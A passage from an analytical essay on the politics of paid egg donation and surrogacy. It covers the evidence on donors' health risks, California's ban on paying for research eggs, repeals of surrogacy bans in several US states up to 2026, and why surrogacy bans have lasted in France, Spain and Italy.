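The main official review came from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health. A committee of experts reviewed studies at the request of California's new stem cell agency and published the results in 2007. California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 926* (2013) cites the review as finding that serious ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome occurs in about 100 to 200 of every 100,000 stimulation cycles. California Assembly's *AB 926* (2013) cites the same review as finding that only 1.4 of every 100,000 women have any symptoms. That is almost certainly a misreading,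 perhaps of a figure for the gravest complications.

Most of the women in those studies were infertile patients. Daniel Bodri and colleagues studied donors, using a Barcelona clinic's records of about 4,000 retrievals between 2001 and 2007. They found 22 moderate or severe cases, all in women who had received the older type of injection to finish ripening the eggs.

Surveys of donors give far higher rates. Wendy Kramer runs the Donor Sibling Registry, which helps donors and donor-conceived families find each other. Live Action News, an anti-abortion site, quotes results from three of her surveys. In the second, from 2014, 32.4% of 176 donors reported at least one complication, a category that included the syndrome, infections and other problems. The first and third asked about the syndrome itself, so they are easier to compare with clinic data.

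| Evidence | Who was counted | What counted as a case | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine review, 2007 | Mostly IVF patients | Serious cases, per cycle | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Barcelona clinic records | Egg donors | Moderate or severe cases, per retrieval | About 0.5% |
| Kramer's first survey | 155 egg donors | Any case a donor reported | 30.3% |
| Kramer's third survey, 2021 | 363 egg donors | Any case a donor reported | 22.4% |

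Much of the gap comes from what each source counts. A donor may report a swollen abdomen and a few days of nausea, whereas a clinic may record only cases that need treatment. Surveys also count women, while clinics usually count cycles, so a woman who donates four times and falls ill once is one case in one woman in a survey but one case in four cycles in a clinic's records.

Symptoms often appear after a donor has gone home, and if she sees another doctor, the clinic may never hear about them. But women who had a bad experience may be more likely to answer a survey, so Kramer's results cannot give the rate for all donors. They do suggest that clinics' figures leave out a lot of illness.

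It is also unclear how well results from patients apply to donors. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought existing data might overstate the risk for healthy women. Pregnancy can prolong the syndrome, and a donor does not become pregnant from the cycle. But young women tend to respond strongly to the hormones and produce more eggs, which increases the risk. Clinics can reduce this risk considerably with the newer injection.

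Much less is known about long-term effects. The committee found no evidence that fertility drugs raise the risk of breast cancer and no systematic evidence that they raise the risk of invasive ovarian cancer. It was more worried about uterine cancer, but the data were too sparse for a conclusion. One study found that the risk of all three seemed to increase with time after treatment, so shorter studies could have missed the increase. The committee found no data suggesting that the surgery harmed later fertility.

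The gap in the evidence has lasted because nobody systematically follows donors. Stevens and Beeson (2010), in *Selling Eggs*, compared the situation with DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to millions of pregnant women for decades before recognising that it caused cancer. In February 2026, the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Submission to the Women Equalities Committee* (2026) still complained that nobody has to track donors in a central database. This lack of follow-up was the campaigners' strongest medical argument, but it supports a registry and a temporary halt better than a permanent ban, because good long-term results would remove the objection.

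### Paying for research eggs in California and New York

In 2006 the California legislature banned paying women more than their direct expenses for research eggs. Proposition 71 already imposed this rule on research funded by the state's stem cell agency, and the new law extended it to all other research in the state. Deborah Ortiz, a Democratic state senator who had worked with women's health groups, was the law's main author, and George Runner, a conservative Republican, introduced it with her. Both houses approved it almost unanimously, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Facts* (2013).

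The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1260* (2006) did much of what the Pro-Choice Alliance wanted. It required researchers to explain the risks in plain language, pay for the treatment of any injury and record all harm to donors. It also barred laboratory employees from supplying eggs for their own team's research. The South Korean cloning scientist Hwang Woo-suk had recently admitted using eggs from junior researchers. The bill expressly exempted other medical care, so fertility clinics could go on paying egg donors.

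In New York, by contrast, the ethics committee of the state's stem cell board decided in 2009 to let state-funded researchers pay egg donors for their time, risk and burden, at rates comparable to those for fertility donors. The National Academies kept their own guideline against payment but accepted that a state could choose differently, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 2531* (2016). The Center for Bioethics and Culture responded with an appeal for donations. Because a board made the decision, opponents had no legislative vote to lobby against. New York still prohibited paying surrogates at the time.

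In 2013 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility specialists, sponsored a bill to lift California's ban. The bill's author, Assembly member Susan Bonilla, argued that stem cell scientists no longer needed many eggs and that the ban was obstructing infertility research. Reprogenetics, a genetics company, said it could not use its California laboratory for research and did that work on the east coast instead.

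The bill's opponents included the California Catholic Conference, California Right to Life and Concerned Women for America, along with the Center for Genetics and Society, Our Bodies Ourselves, Friends of the Earth and the Pro-Choice Alliance. They opposed it without a joint manifesto. Concerned Women for America objected to making eggs a commodity, while the progressive groups focused on health risks and on researchers' incentive to collect as many eggs as possible.

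Other feminists supported payment. Planned Parenthood's California affiliates and the state branch of the National Organization for Women argued that women should be able to accept the same compensation as other research subjects. Opponents answered that researchers study what happens to ordinary subjects but are interested only in an egg donor's eggs.

The bill passed the Assembly by 54 to 20 and the Senate by 24 to 9. All 20 Assembly members who voted against it were Republicans, so the progressive opponents had not won a single Democratic vote there. But in August Governor Jerry Brown, a Democrat who had once trained to be a Jesuit priest, vetoed it. "Not everything in life is for sale nor should it be," he wrote. He added that women could hardly give informed consent when the long-term risks were not adequately known, and that paying them thousands of dollars would make the problem worse.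 Like the judges in Baby M, Brown used both the corruption and the coercion objections.

Arguing that women needed protection created a problem for feminists. During the same session, opponents of a bill to let nurses perform some abortions also said they were protecting women's health. *Eggs and Abortion* (2015), which Jesudason wrote with the sociologist Tracy Weitz, examined how ideological opponents used this language in the two debates. If poor data justified overriding a woman's decision to sell her eggs, anti-abortion campaigners could try to apply the same reasoning to abortion. The progressive groups could reply that abortion is far better studied, and that they objected to payment, not to the woman's choice to donate.

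Another repeal bill passed the Assembly by 65 to 3 in 2016 but did not become law. Ortiz opposed it, saying that research on the risks had advanced very little in ten years.

The sponsors succeeded in 2019. LegiScan's *Votes* (2019) records final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 28 to 4 in the Senate. Eighteen progressive groups signed the Center for Genetics and Society's *AB 922 (Burke) Deserves a Veto* (2019), which asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. The signers included the National Center for Lesbian Rights, which had supported the bills of 2013 and 2016, but no religious conservative group. Newsom signed the bill in October. The Center for Genetics and Society blamed the fertility industry for misleading legislators about the risks. The sponsors had also made the bill easier to support by adding a bill of rights for donors, a duty to report data on them and an expiry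 date.

The expiry date mattered most in the end. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 922* (2019) required researchers to compensate donors only until 1 January 2024, when the old ban would return. The opponents had lost the vote overwhelmingly, but the ban returned without their having to win another, and FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code* shows it was still in place at the start of 2026.

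### Why fertility clinics can still pay

The argument most awkward for the ban's defenders came from the National Center for Lesbian Rights, which asked in 2016 why a woman could accept money for eggs that go to an infertile couple but not for eggs that go to a laboratory. Few American politicians wanted to make the rules consistent by banning payment in both cases.

Most states had no law restricting the fertility trade when it began. The 1984 federal law against selling organs does not cover eggs, and few state legislatures passed laws of their own, though Louisiana prohibits egg sales. Clinics mostly regulated themselves. In 2007 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised that payments above $5,000 needed justification and those above $10,000 were inappropriate. A 2010 report from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, found that nearly half the advertisements it examined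 on college campuses exceeded the recommended levels. The average offer was about $9,000 and the highest was $50,000. Donors then sued the society for fixing prices, and in 2016 it agreed to drop the figures.

Once the trade was established, infertile couples, gay fathers, clinics and donors all stood to lose from a ban. The trade's opponents had no common proposal, because most of the feminists, unlike the Catholic Church, did not want to stop couples from using donated eggs. A ban on paying for research eggs affected only a small number of scientists, which probably explains why it passed so easily in 2006.

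European governments generally began with the principle that nobody should profit from the human body. The Council of Europe wrote it into a 1997 convention on biomedicine, and a 2004 European Union directive required member states to try to ensure that donations of tissues and cells are voluntary and unpaid. Donors may receive compensation for expenses and inconvenience. France reimburses costs, Britain allows a fixed sum of just under £1,000, and Germany prohibits egg donation. Spanish clinics commonly pay about €1,000 in compensation, which can still attract a student or an unemployed woman. The European rule therefore reduces the financial incentive but doesn't remove it.

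California's legislature regulated egg donation for fertility treatment much more lightly than donation for research. In 2009, three years after banning payment for research eggs, it required advertisements for fertility donors to mention that there may be risks.

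## Defending a ban against repeal: American states from 2004 to 2026

Supporters of New York's 1992 ban on paid surrogacy hoped that other states would copy it and that the practice would die out, but according to Scott, the campaign peaked that year. In 2004 Illinois passed a law that makes the couple who commission a gestational surrogacy the child's legal parents from birth. It passed the House 113 to 0 and the Senate 53 to 0. *Surrogacy and the Politics of Pregnancy* (Joslin 2020) reports that every state that wrote a comprehensive surrogacy law between the mid-1990s and 2020 allowed at least some forms of the practice.

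States then also began to lift the restrictions they had adopted after Baby M. The third column gives the date each change took effect.

| Place | Restriction | Ended | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia | Ban on all surrogacy contracts (1993) | 2017 | Surrogacy legal, paid or unpaid |
| New Jersey | Court ruling against paid contracts (1988) | 2018, for gestational surrogacy only | Gestational contracts enforceable |
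| Washington State | Ban on paid contracts (1989) | 2019 | Paid surrogacy legal |
| New York | Ban on paid contracts (1992) | 2021, for gestational surrogacy only | Paid gestational surrogacy legal |
| Michigan | Ban on paid contracts (1988) | 2025 | Paid surrogacy legal |

Scott wrote in 2009, before any of these repeals, that hostility to surrogacy was fading. The reasons she gave explain much of what came later.

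### Why the baby-selling charge weakened

It was easy to accuse William Stern of buying a baby because Mary Beth Whitehead was the child's genetic mother. In gestational surrogacy, the baby is often conceived from the paying couple's own egg and sperm, and few people will believe that such a couple are buying a baby. Opponents can still object that the couple are paying the woman who gives birth to give up her claim to the child.

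Gestational surrogacy became the usual arrangement soon after California's Supreme Court ruled for the Calverts in 1993. It gave couples more legal certainty, and IVF had become more reliable. Scott cites figures showing that an IVF attempt produced a child 10% to 15% of the time in 1985, and 30% to 35% of the time for women under 35 by 2002.

Judges also found fault with early laws that applied to both kinds of surrogacy. In 1994 an Arizona appeals court struck down a provision that made the surrogate the legal mother, because the state let a genetic father, but not a genetic mother, prove parentage. A federal court later rejected a similar rule in Utah. Even in New Jersey, a judge decided in 2000 that a child's genetic parents could be listed on the birth certificate after a waiting period, but refused to enforce the surrogate's promise to give up her rights.

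These couples wanted a court only to name the parents of a particular child, and someone who opposed the surrogacy contract might still agree that the child needed parents. Legislators came to see the problem in the same way. If a couple divorced during the pregnancy or refused a disabled baby, nobody could be sure who was responsible for the child. In 2003 the Illinois Supreme Court asked the legislature to settle such questions, and the legislature responded with the 2004 law. The national body that drafts model state laws had already stopped offering states the option of declaring surrogacy contracts void, reasoning that people would keep making them.

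The Illinois law required the surrogate to have given birth before and the couple to have a medical need. Nidhi Desai, a lawyer who helped draft it, told Scott that few people and no women's groups spoke against it.

### What happened to the surrogates

Scott also argues that the alarm subsided because many of the predicted harms did not occur. Some of the best evidence on surrogates' feelings comes from Britain, where Vasanti Jadva, Susan Golombok and colleagues interviewed 34 surrogates about a year after the birth. About a third had found the first weeks after handing over the child difficult, and two still had some difficulty a year later. Ten years later, the researchers reached 20 of the women, and none regretted being a surrogate.

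These results are reassuring about the harm that people feared most after watching Whitehead. But the sample is small, and the women who dropped out may have been less content. British law also limits a surrogate's payment to reasonable expenses and treats her as the legal mother until a court transfers parenthood. The study therefore cannot show how an American woman fares under a commercial contract that she cannot escape.

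Evidence of physical danger is newer and more worrying. In 2024 Maria Velez and colleagues published a study of about 863,000 single births in Ontario between 2012 and 2021, including 806 to gestational surrogates. They counted severe illness in the mother up to six weeks after the birth, such as heavy bleeding, severe pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) and serious infection.

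| Pregnancy | Severe illness in the mother | Severe illness in the newborn |
|---|---|---|
| Conceived without treatment | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| Conceived by IVF, for the woman herself | 4.3% | 8.9% |
| Carried by a gestational surrogate | 7.8% | 6.6% |

After adjusting for differences such as age, weight and income, the researchers estimated that surrogates had about 3.3 times the risk of women who conceived without treatment and nearly twice the risk of IVF patients. The higher risk is surprising because clinics are supposed to choose healthy women who have already had uncomplicated pregnancies. One likely cause is that some of the surrogates did not meet those standards. Another is that the embryo comes from another woman's egg, since women who become pregnant with donated eggs also have higher rates of pre-eclampsia.

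The surrogate group included only about 63 severe cases, so the estimates are imprecise. More than nine in ten surrogates had no severe illness. A second study from Ontario, published in 2025, found about seven new diagnoses of mental illness per hundred surrogates a year, compared with about five per hundred other mothers. This finding fits poorly with the British interviews, though a woman can become depressed without regretting the surrogacy.

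The Ontario results are useful but awkward for opponents of surrogacy. Canada forbids paying surrogates more than their expenses, so payment cannot easily explain the risk. Campaigners who rely on these figures therefore have a reason to restrict unpaid surrogacy too, which many feminists are unwilling to do. The risk also seems to come partly from the gestational method, which had made surrogacy more acceptable to judges and legislators. The main study appeared in September 2024, after the last of the five repeals had become law.

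### New claimants and the case for legal surrogacy

In 1987 the typical couple seeking a surrogate were married and infertile. By 2005 The New York Times was profiling women who bore children for gay couples, and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, many Democrats saw restrictions on surrogacy as restrictions on gay families. Brad Hoylman in New York and Jamie Pedersen in Washington State, the legislators who sponsored their states' repeal bills, had both become fathers with the help of surrogates in California.

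Supporting a surrogacy ban became politically harder for the coalition's liberal members. New York's 1992 ban hurt brokers and some infertile couples, who had barely organised. By 2019, supporting the ban put a liberal New Yorker in conflict with gay-rights groups that supported her party. Infertile people had also organised, and by 2008 their national association, Resolve, was lobbying for surrogacy bills alongside state bar associations.

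Feminist arguments for allowing surrogacy had also become more detailed. Joslin, who drafted the 2017 version of the model state law on parentage, argues that legal surrogacy serves liberty by letting a woman decide whether to carry a child for someone else, and equality by letting single people and gay couples have children. Joslin adds that people in places with bans make arrangements anyway, often abroad or in secret, and that the surrogate may then have few protections.

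Yet Joslin criticises many of the permissive laws for giving too much power to the couple. Some states allow contracts that require a surrogate to undergo medical treatment, possibly including a caesarean, even if she objects at the time. Illinois lets a contract require her to follow medical advice and give up alcohol and tobacco. The feminists who opposed surrogacy in the 1980s feared this sort of control over women's bodies, but Joslin's remedy is a better statute, which would answer much of the coercion objection without a ban.

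### Why women's groups stopped campaigning

In 2008 Minnesota's legislature passed a bill almost identical to the Illinois law, by nearly two to one. The Minnesota Family Council, a Christian conservative group, called it "legalized baby-selling", and several anti-abortion groups opposed it. Scott found no sign that any women's organisation took part. Governor Tim Pawlenty, a Republican, vetoed the bill.

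The phrase about baby-selling could have come from a feminist brief in Baby M. Scott suggests that women's groups may have dropped the issue because opponents of abortion were increasingly using their arguments. Feminists who repeated an argument in 2008 could help a movement they were fighting everywhere else. Whittier found the same harm to reputation in the pornography campaigns. It tends to grow because, once most feminists have left, nearly all the remaining defenders of a ban are conservatives, and any feminist who returns looks more isolated.

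The timing fits Scott's suggestion but does not prove it. The law professor Sara Ainsworth, whom Joslin cites, offers a simpler explanation: feminists disagreed so much about surrogacy that they could rarely intervene effectively. A divided organisation has reason to keep quiet whatever its opponents do. Later cases in which surrogates willingly handed over the child also did not provoke the anger over custody that had united feminists behind Whitehead. Some groups even changed position, including the New York branch of the National Organization for Women, which had lobbied for the 1992 ban and later supported its repeal.

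### New York, 2019 and 2020

Hoylman and Amy Paulin, an Assembly member from Westchester, had been trying to legalise paid gestational surrogacy in New York since 2012. Their chances improved in January 2019, when Democrats took control of the state Senate. Governor Andrew Cuomo supported their bill, although his father, Mario Cuomo, had proposed and signed the ban. The Senate passed the bill in June.

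Feminists put up the main resistance in the Assembly, where Democrats had a large majority. Gloria Steinem, who had signed the feminists' brief in Baby M, wrote that poor women would become "commercialized vessels for rent". She did not object to unpaid surrogacy, which was already legal. Deborah Glick, the first openly gay member of the state legislature, objected to the commodification of women and doubted that many gay people could afford surrogacy anyway. Her opposition made it harder to present the bill simply as a gay-rights measure.

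The New York State Catholic Conference, which had supported the ban, also opposed the bill, but it had little influence over the Democrats who would decide the matter. Speaker Carl Heastie said that many members, including most of the Assembly's Democratic women, had concerns about the bill, and he did not hold a vote. Feminists had the decisive votes in Albany, unlike in Congress, where conservatives had supplied nearly all the votes to ban cloning and progressives had made support for the ban look broader.

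They were also the partners the bill's sponsors could hope to satisfy. Catholic opponents wanted no surrogacy at all, whereas many Assembly Democrats wanted to know how the state would protect surrogates. Some supporters of legalisation shared that concern. In April 2019, Joslin and other scholars and advocates had written to Cuomo about changes to the bill.

Cuomo put the proposal into his budget for 2020. The final version included a bill of rights for surrogates, which gave them several protections:

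- The surrogate makes all decisions about her own health and the pregnancy, including whether to have an abortion or a caesarean.
- She chooses her own lawyer, independent of the couple's, and the couple pay.
- The couple pay for health insurance that lasts until a year after the birth, and for life insurance.
- Surrogacy agencies need a licence from the state's Department of Health.

These terms addressed several of the judges' complaints in Baby M, such as Whitehead's lack of independent legal advice. They did not address Steinem's objection to payment or give a gestational surrogate time after the birth to change her mind. Paid contracts in which the surrogate uses her own egg, as Whitehead did, remained void.

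The legislature approved the budget in early April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 in New York City. Because surrogacy was part of a budget bill, Assembly members could not reject it without rejecting the rest of that bill. The new protections probably reassured some members who had hesitated in 2019, but nobody can tell how many because the Assembly never voted on surrogacy alone. The coalition had stopped a separate bill in both 1987 and 2019, but it had no comparable way to stop a governor who tied the repeal to the budget.

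### New Jersey and Michigan

New Jersey's restriction depended on the Baby M ruling. In 2012 and 2015, the legislature passed bills to permit gestational surrogacy, but Governor Chris Christie, a Republican, vetoed both. His Democratic successor, Phil Murphy, signed a similar bill in May 2018, a few months after taking office. The law made gestational contracts enforceable and let couples pay the surrogate's reasonable living expenses. A surrogate who, like Whitehead, is the child's genetic mother can still rely on the 1988 ruling.

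Michigan had one of the harshest bans. Joslin notes that a surrogate or would-be parent who knowingly entered a paid contract risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in jail. The state also made unpaid surrogacy difficult. Tammy and Jordan Myers, from Grand Rapids, had twins through an unpaid surrogate in 2021 after Tammy was treated for breast cancer. The twins were genetically theirs, but judges refused to recognise the couple as the parents, so they had to adopt the babies. Their case gave supporters of repeal a sympathetic story, as Whitehead's had once done for opponents of surrogacy.

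Democrats won control of both chambers in 2022 while keeping the governorship, and passed the repeal in the spring of 2024. The Michigan Catholic Conference and most Republican legislators opposed it. In both states the restriction survived until Democrats held the legislature and the governor's office. By then Democrats had little reason to think their own side wanted to keep the law, so it lacked the protection against a change of party that a cross-ideological coalition should have given it.

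### Minnesota and Louisiana

A partnership still formed in Minnesota in 2014, when the legislature considered another bill to enforce surrogacy contracts. The Minnesota Catholic Conference worked against it with Kathleen Sloan, then a board member of the National Organization for Women, and the bill did not become law. Sloan gave the opponents a feminist voice that they had lacked in 2008.

Her influence on the result is uncertain, because Pawlenty had stopped the earlier bill without any feminist help. Sloan also did not win over her organisation's members. The New York branch's support for repeal in 2019 shows how much a board member's opinion could differ from that of activists elsewhere. And the allies in Minnesota were trying to stop a new law, which is usually easier than saving an old one, since a bill can fail at any stage.

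In Louisiana the dispute was mostly among Christian conservatives. Gary Smith, a Democratic state senator who had two children through surrogacy, and Joseph Lopinto, a Republican representative, wanted to recognise surrogacy for married heterosexual couples using their own eggs and sperm. Supporters said it would help such couples have families. The Catholic bishops and the Louisiana Family Forum, an influential evangelical group, opposed it. Governor Bobby Jindal, a Republican, vetoed bills in 2013 and 2014. John Bel Edwards, a Catholic Democrat who opposed abortion, signed a version in 2016.

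That law also penalised most other arrangements, so it was both a concession and a stricter ban. Conservatives could pass it without feminist votes, but they had to decide what to do about infertile couples in their own churches, and many preferred an exception to a complete ban. Idaho's Republican-controlled legislature went further in 2023 and wrote surrogacy agencies' existing practices into law, with support from both parties. Brown reported that one sponsor, the Democrat Brooke Green, later had a son through a surrogate after a breast cancer diagnosis.

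### The Alaska surrogate in Texas

In 2026 opponents of surrogacy again had a mother to defend in a custody case. McKenna West, a nurse from Alaska, was carrying a child for Nausheen Gilkar and Omar Ahmed, a Los Angeles couple who had been through eight rounds of IVF. About halfway through the pregnancy, doctors found that the baby had hypoplastic left heart syndrome, in which the left side of the heart is underdeveloped. Children with the condition need several operations and may still die. The couple asked about an abortion. They say West agreed to have one and then changed her mind, while West says they tried to force her.

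Luthra told PBS, in an interview with Nawaz and Quran, that West testified that an anti-abortion group then put her in touch with lawyers and flew her to Texas, where abortion is illegal. A California court had ruled in June that Gilkar and Ahmed were the legal parents. West gave birth in Dallas in August and sought custody. *Parental rights battle in Dallas could deter surrogacy in Texas* (Ma, 2026) quotes the couple's lawyer as saying that the baby had heart surgery with their consent. On 25 August, a judge heard both women testify and extended by 14 days an order keeping West from the child while the judge considered who should make his medical decisions, according to *What we learned at Tuesday’s tense, tearful Dallas hearing* (Osibamowo, 2026).

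The case clearly resembles Baby M, but the mother's supporters are different. Feminists demonstrated outside the courthouse for Whitehead. West's lawyers come from the Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group that opposes abortion, and Texas's Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, intervened on her side while running for the US Senate. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, was also working with her. Her lawyers argued that the parents could not be trusted with the child because they had considered an abortion. A feminist might sympathise with a woman who refused to end a pregnancy under pressure, but supporting West in court would have put her on the same side as people making that argument.

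Abortion opponents were already campaigning. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Texas Senate's health committee had scheduled a hearing for 8 July on barring foreign nationals from using surrogates in the state, and that the only advocacy group it invited was Jennifer Lahl's Center for Bioethics and Culture. After West gave birth, Tom Oliverson, a Republican state representative, promised to prioritize legislation against surrogacy in the session that starts in January 2027.

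Texas Right to Life expected the state Senate to pass a surrogacy bill, possibly a ban on commercial surrogacy. Its president, John Seago, told Luthra that some lawmakers were sceptical of outlawing all surrogacy, and he put the issue in the "second tier" of his group's priorities, below abortion. The law professor Rachel Rebouché pointed out that even a complete ban would not stop Texans from hiring a surrogate in another state.

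Two steps against surrogacy in Florida did not depend on a feminist partner. The state had already acted against some foreign clients. A law that took effect on 1 July 2026 voids a gestational contract if any party is a citizen or resident of a "foreign country of concern", according to ASRM's *The Current Landscape of International/Foreign Intended Parentage (IP) Exclusion Laws*. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was separately arguing in court that surrogacy violates the US Constitution. If judges agreed, opponents could end surrogacy in Florida without winning a vote.

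### Is there a feminist partner in 2026?

By late August, press reports on the Texas campaign had named no American feminist organisation among its supporters. Surrogacy does have feminist opponents abroad. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who defends surrogacy, wrote that every speaker at an online meeting of women's rights groups had condemned it, and that more than 250 women's organisations from 18 countries wanted a total ban. Live Action quoted Caplan's complaint about an alliance of religious groups, feminists and some of the "Make America Healthy Again" movement, which formed around the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Newsweek reported that the United Nations special rapporteur on violence against women had also called for the abolition of surrogacy.

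American conservatives can quote these feminists without working with them, as Norsigian and Jesudason discovered in Missouri. The Washington Examiner's *The ethics of surrogacy* cites a regional director of the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women, an international feminist organisation, who says that surrogacy is not a good industry for women.

In August a fellow of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute in Washington, called for a real alliance between social conservatives and feminists. He argued in his newsletter, ptbwrites, that even regulating surrogacy would probably require the two groups to work together. He wants a ban but accepts that conservatives might have to settle for less, such as stronger safeguards for the surrogate. He blames the lack of progress on distrust on both sides and on progressives' reluctance to limit reproductive choice. But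 in the same essay he attacks Massachusetts for loosening its limits on late abortions, which is unlikely to attract the feminists he hopes to persuade.

Other conservatives reject the compromise. In *Turning Children into Commodities* (2026), Emma Waters of the Heritage Foundation argues that better regulation cannot fix something inherently wrong. She compares surrogacy to baby-selling, with only the timing different. Waters had earlier attributed the push for IVF and commercial surrogacy to "the pro-abortion and the LGBTQ coalitions", according to *Project 2025 leader The Heritage Foundation is on an anti-surrogacy crusade*, from the progressive watchdog Media Matters. A feminist who supports abortion and gay rights could accept Waters's description of the market but could hardly agree with her about who is to blame.

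Feminists have had more reason for caution since 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. The law professors Dov Fox and Mary Ziegler proposed federal legislation on IVF that both sides of the abortion dispute might accept. Mutcherson (2025) replied that they had taken too little account of how radical politics had become and of the country's history of discriminatory rules on reproduction. The same doubts apply to surrogacy, because feminists who help restrict it cannot control what a legislature does next.

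A narrower agreement may be possible on abortion clauses in surrogacy contracts. *The Preventing Forced Abortions Act Is Necessary*, from the conservative legal group ACLJ, supports a federal bill that would bar federal courts from enforcing clauses that require an abortion and stop couples from withholding pay from a surrogate who refuses one. New York's law already leaves the decision to the surrogate. Feminists could support the protection against forced abortion, but they would want equal protection for a surrogate who chooses to have one, and anti-abortion groups would not agree to that.

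### Republicans and IVF

Republicans also disagree among themselves, because many of their voters have used IVF or know someone who has. In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful-death law, and several clinics stopped treatment. Within three weeks the state's Republican legislature passed a law protecting clinics from lawsuits. During that year's campaign Donald Trump promised to make IVF cheaper, and in October 2025 he announced a deal with a drug company to lower the price of fertility medicines.

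Party activists have moved the other way. Brown reported that Republicans in Idaho and four other states added language against IVF to their platforms in the two years to August 2026. The Texas party hoped to ban both IVF and surrogacy in the 2027 session, according to *Texas GOP Hopes to Ban IVF, Surrogacy in Next Year's Legislative Session* (Seamon, 2026). Legislators have been more careful. By June 2026, members of at least 17 state legislatures had introduced 36 bills that year to give embryos or fetuses the rights of persons, but opponents defeated them by warning that they could restrict IVF. Republicans in Congress had also blocked a bill to protect IVF, however, so the party had not committed to defending it either.

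Surrogacy is an easier target than IVF because fewer people use it. Ziegler told Luthra that Americans know less about surrogacy and may be less eager to protect it. But campaigners who object to making and freezing embryos also have reason to oppose IVF, and both infertile Republicans and feminists can see this. A bill limited to foreign clients avoids the problem because it leaves IVF alone and doesn't restrict American couples. It would also leave most American surrogacy legal.

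## Keeping surrogacy bans in Europe when the partners distrust each other

France, Germany, Italy and Spain still ban surrogacy or refuse to enforce the contracts, under rules adopted between 1988 and 2004. Portugal has come closest to following the American states. Its parliament legalised unpaid surrogacy in 2016 and, after the constitutional court struck down parts of the law, again in 2021. But Izzo (2023) told Italian deputies in *Audizione presso la Commissione Giustizia della Camera dei Deputati* that the Portuguese government had still not issued the decree that would put the law into effect.

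European feminists and Catholics trust each other no more than their American counterparts do, so trust cannot explain why the surrogacy bans have lasted. The bans may have lasted because they rest on older and broader legal principles, because the main left-wing parties also opposed surrogacy, or because couples who wanted a surrogate could go abroad.

### Old principles of law

Most of these countries acted against surrogacy before it was an industry with the money to oppose restrictions. In 1989 France's highest civil court upheld the dissolution of Alma Mater, an association that matched couples with surrogates. In 1991 the court ruled that nobody may make a contract over a human body or a child's legal parentage. Parliament wrote the rule into the Civil Code in 1994, alongside a general ban on trade in parts of the body. Spain made surrogacy contracts void in 1988, in its first law on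 fertility treatment.

Italian judges also first relied on general law but disagreed about what it required. Gallo and Re (2023), two lawyers who oppose the ban, recall that a court in Monza voided a paid surrogacy contract, while a court in Rome authorised an unpaid surrogacy. Parliament banned both kinds in 2004.

Repeal is harder when a ban rests on an old principle. A French legislator who wants to allow surrogacy has to explain why pregnancy should be an exception to a rule that also covers kidneys and blood. But American states legislated when the trade was small too, and New Jersey's legislature replaced the Baby M ruling 30 years later even though the court had based the ruling on general adoption law.

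Italy also shows that a ban does not survive just because it is old. *Per un dibattito civile sulla gpa* (Carloni 2024) recounts how left-wing women in parliament fought the 2004 law, which restricted many fertility treatments. The Constitutional Court has since struck down much of the law, including the ban on donated eggs and sperm in 2014. The surrogacy ban was in the same article but survived, and in 2017 the court described surrogacy as an intolerable offence to women's dignity.

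### Opposition on the left

Party politics explains more. New Jersey and Michigan lifted their restrictions once Democrats held both the legislature and the governor's office. France and Spain have also had left-wing governments, but the main party of the left in each country opposed surrogacy.

The French Socialists legalised same-sex marriage in 2013 but kept the surrogacy ban. In 2014 two of the party's elder statesmen, Lionel Jospin and Jacques Delors, signed an open letter urging President François Hollande to keep opposing surrogacy, and his prime minister, Manuel Valls, promised that it would stay illegal. In 2021 Emmanuel Macron's centrist majority opened fertility treatment to lesbian couples and single women, and again kept the ban. French politicians could therefore support gay families without supporting surrogacy, which became hard for American Democrats to do.

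In Spain the pressure for legalisation came from Ciudadanos, a liberal party that proposed to allow unpaid surrogacy in 2017. The Socialists rejected the proposal, and in 2023 their coalition government passed a law that describes surrogacy as a form of violence against women and forbids agencies to advertise it.

The Italian left is more divided. In 2023 feminists, the lesbian organisation ArciLesbica and the women's association UDI asked Elly Schlein, the new leader of the Democratic Party, to oppose the use of surrogacy abroad. Other feminists replied in an open letter calling for dialogue instead of appeals, and Schlein offered to talk to all of them, according to D'Elia (2023), in *Gpa. Il diritto in carne e ossa*. The same year 500 prominent people on the Italian left signed a petition condemning surrogacy, the National Catholic Register reported. Because it is so divided, the Democratic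 Party is unlikely to lead a campaign for repeal, and opponents of surrogacy cannot count on it to defend the ban.

The left's opposition may partly result from the bans. A politician who opposes surrogacy offends fewer people where no clinic, agency or surrogate earns a living from it.

### The option of going abroad

Europeans with enough money have long been able to hire a surrogate in California, Ukraine or Georgia. About 250 Italian couples do so each year, 90% of them heterosexual, according to The Washington Times (2024). People who hire surrogates abroad would gain most from repeal, and many of them have had a child without it.

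People who use a surrogate abroad need their home country to recognise the child as theirs when they return, which is a smaller demand than legalising surrogacy. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that France could not refuse to recognise the legal tie between a surrogate-born child and the genetic father, but France could comply and keep its ban. From 2010 Spain let its consulates register such children if a foreign court had confirmed who the parents were. Concessions like these help the families with the most sympathetic complaint, which weakens the case against the ban.

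Americans could also travel for surrogacy, however. Brad Hoylman and Jamie Pedersen did, and then sponsored repeals at home. Travel can postpone a campaign for repeal, but it also produces parents with a personal reason to lead one.

Two governments have recently made it harder to go abroad for surrogacy. In 2025 Spain's Socialist-led government stopped consulates from registering children born this way, so parents now have to establish the genetic father's paternity in Spain and the other parent has to adopt. Italy's right-wing government made surrogacy abroad a crime. If the option of going abroad has reduced opposition to the bans, opposition should now grow in both countries. In November 2024 more than 50 Italian couples were preparing to challenge the new law in court, according to ANSA's *Over 50 couples to appeal agst surrogacy universal crime* (2024).

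Comparing three countries cannot separate causes that reinforce one another. But opposition on the left best explains why the bans survived changes of government, and that opposition is due in large part to feminists who reject any association with the right.

### How the partners treat each other

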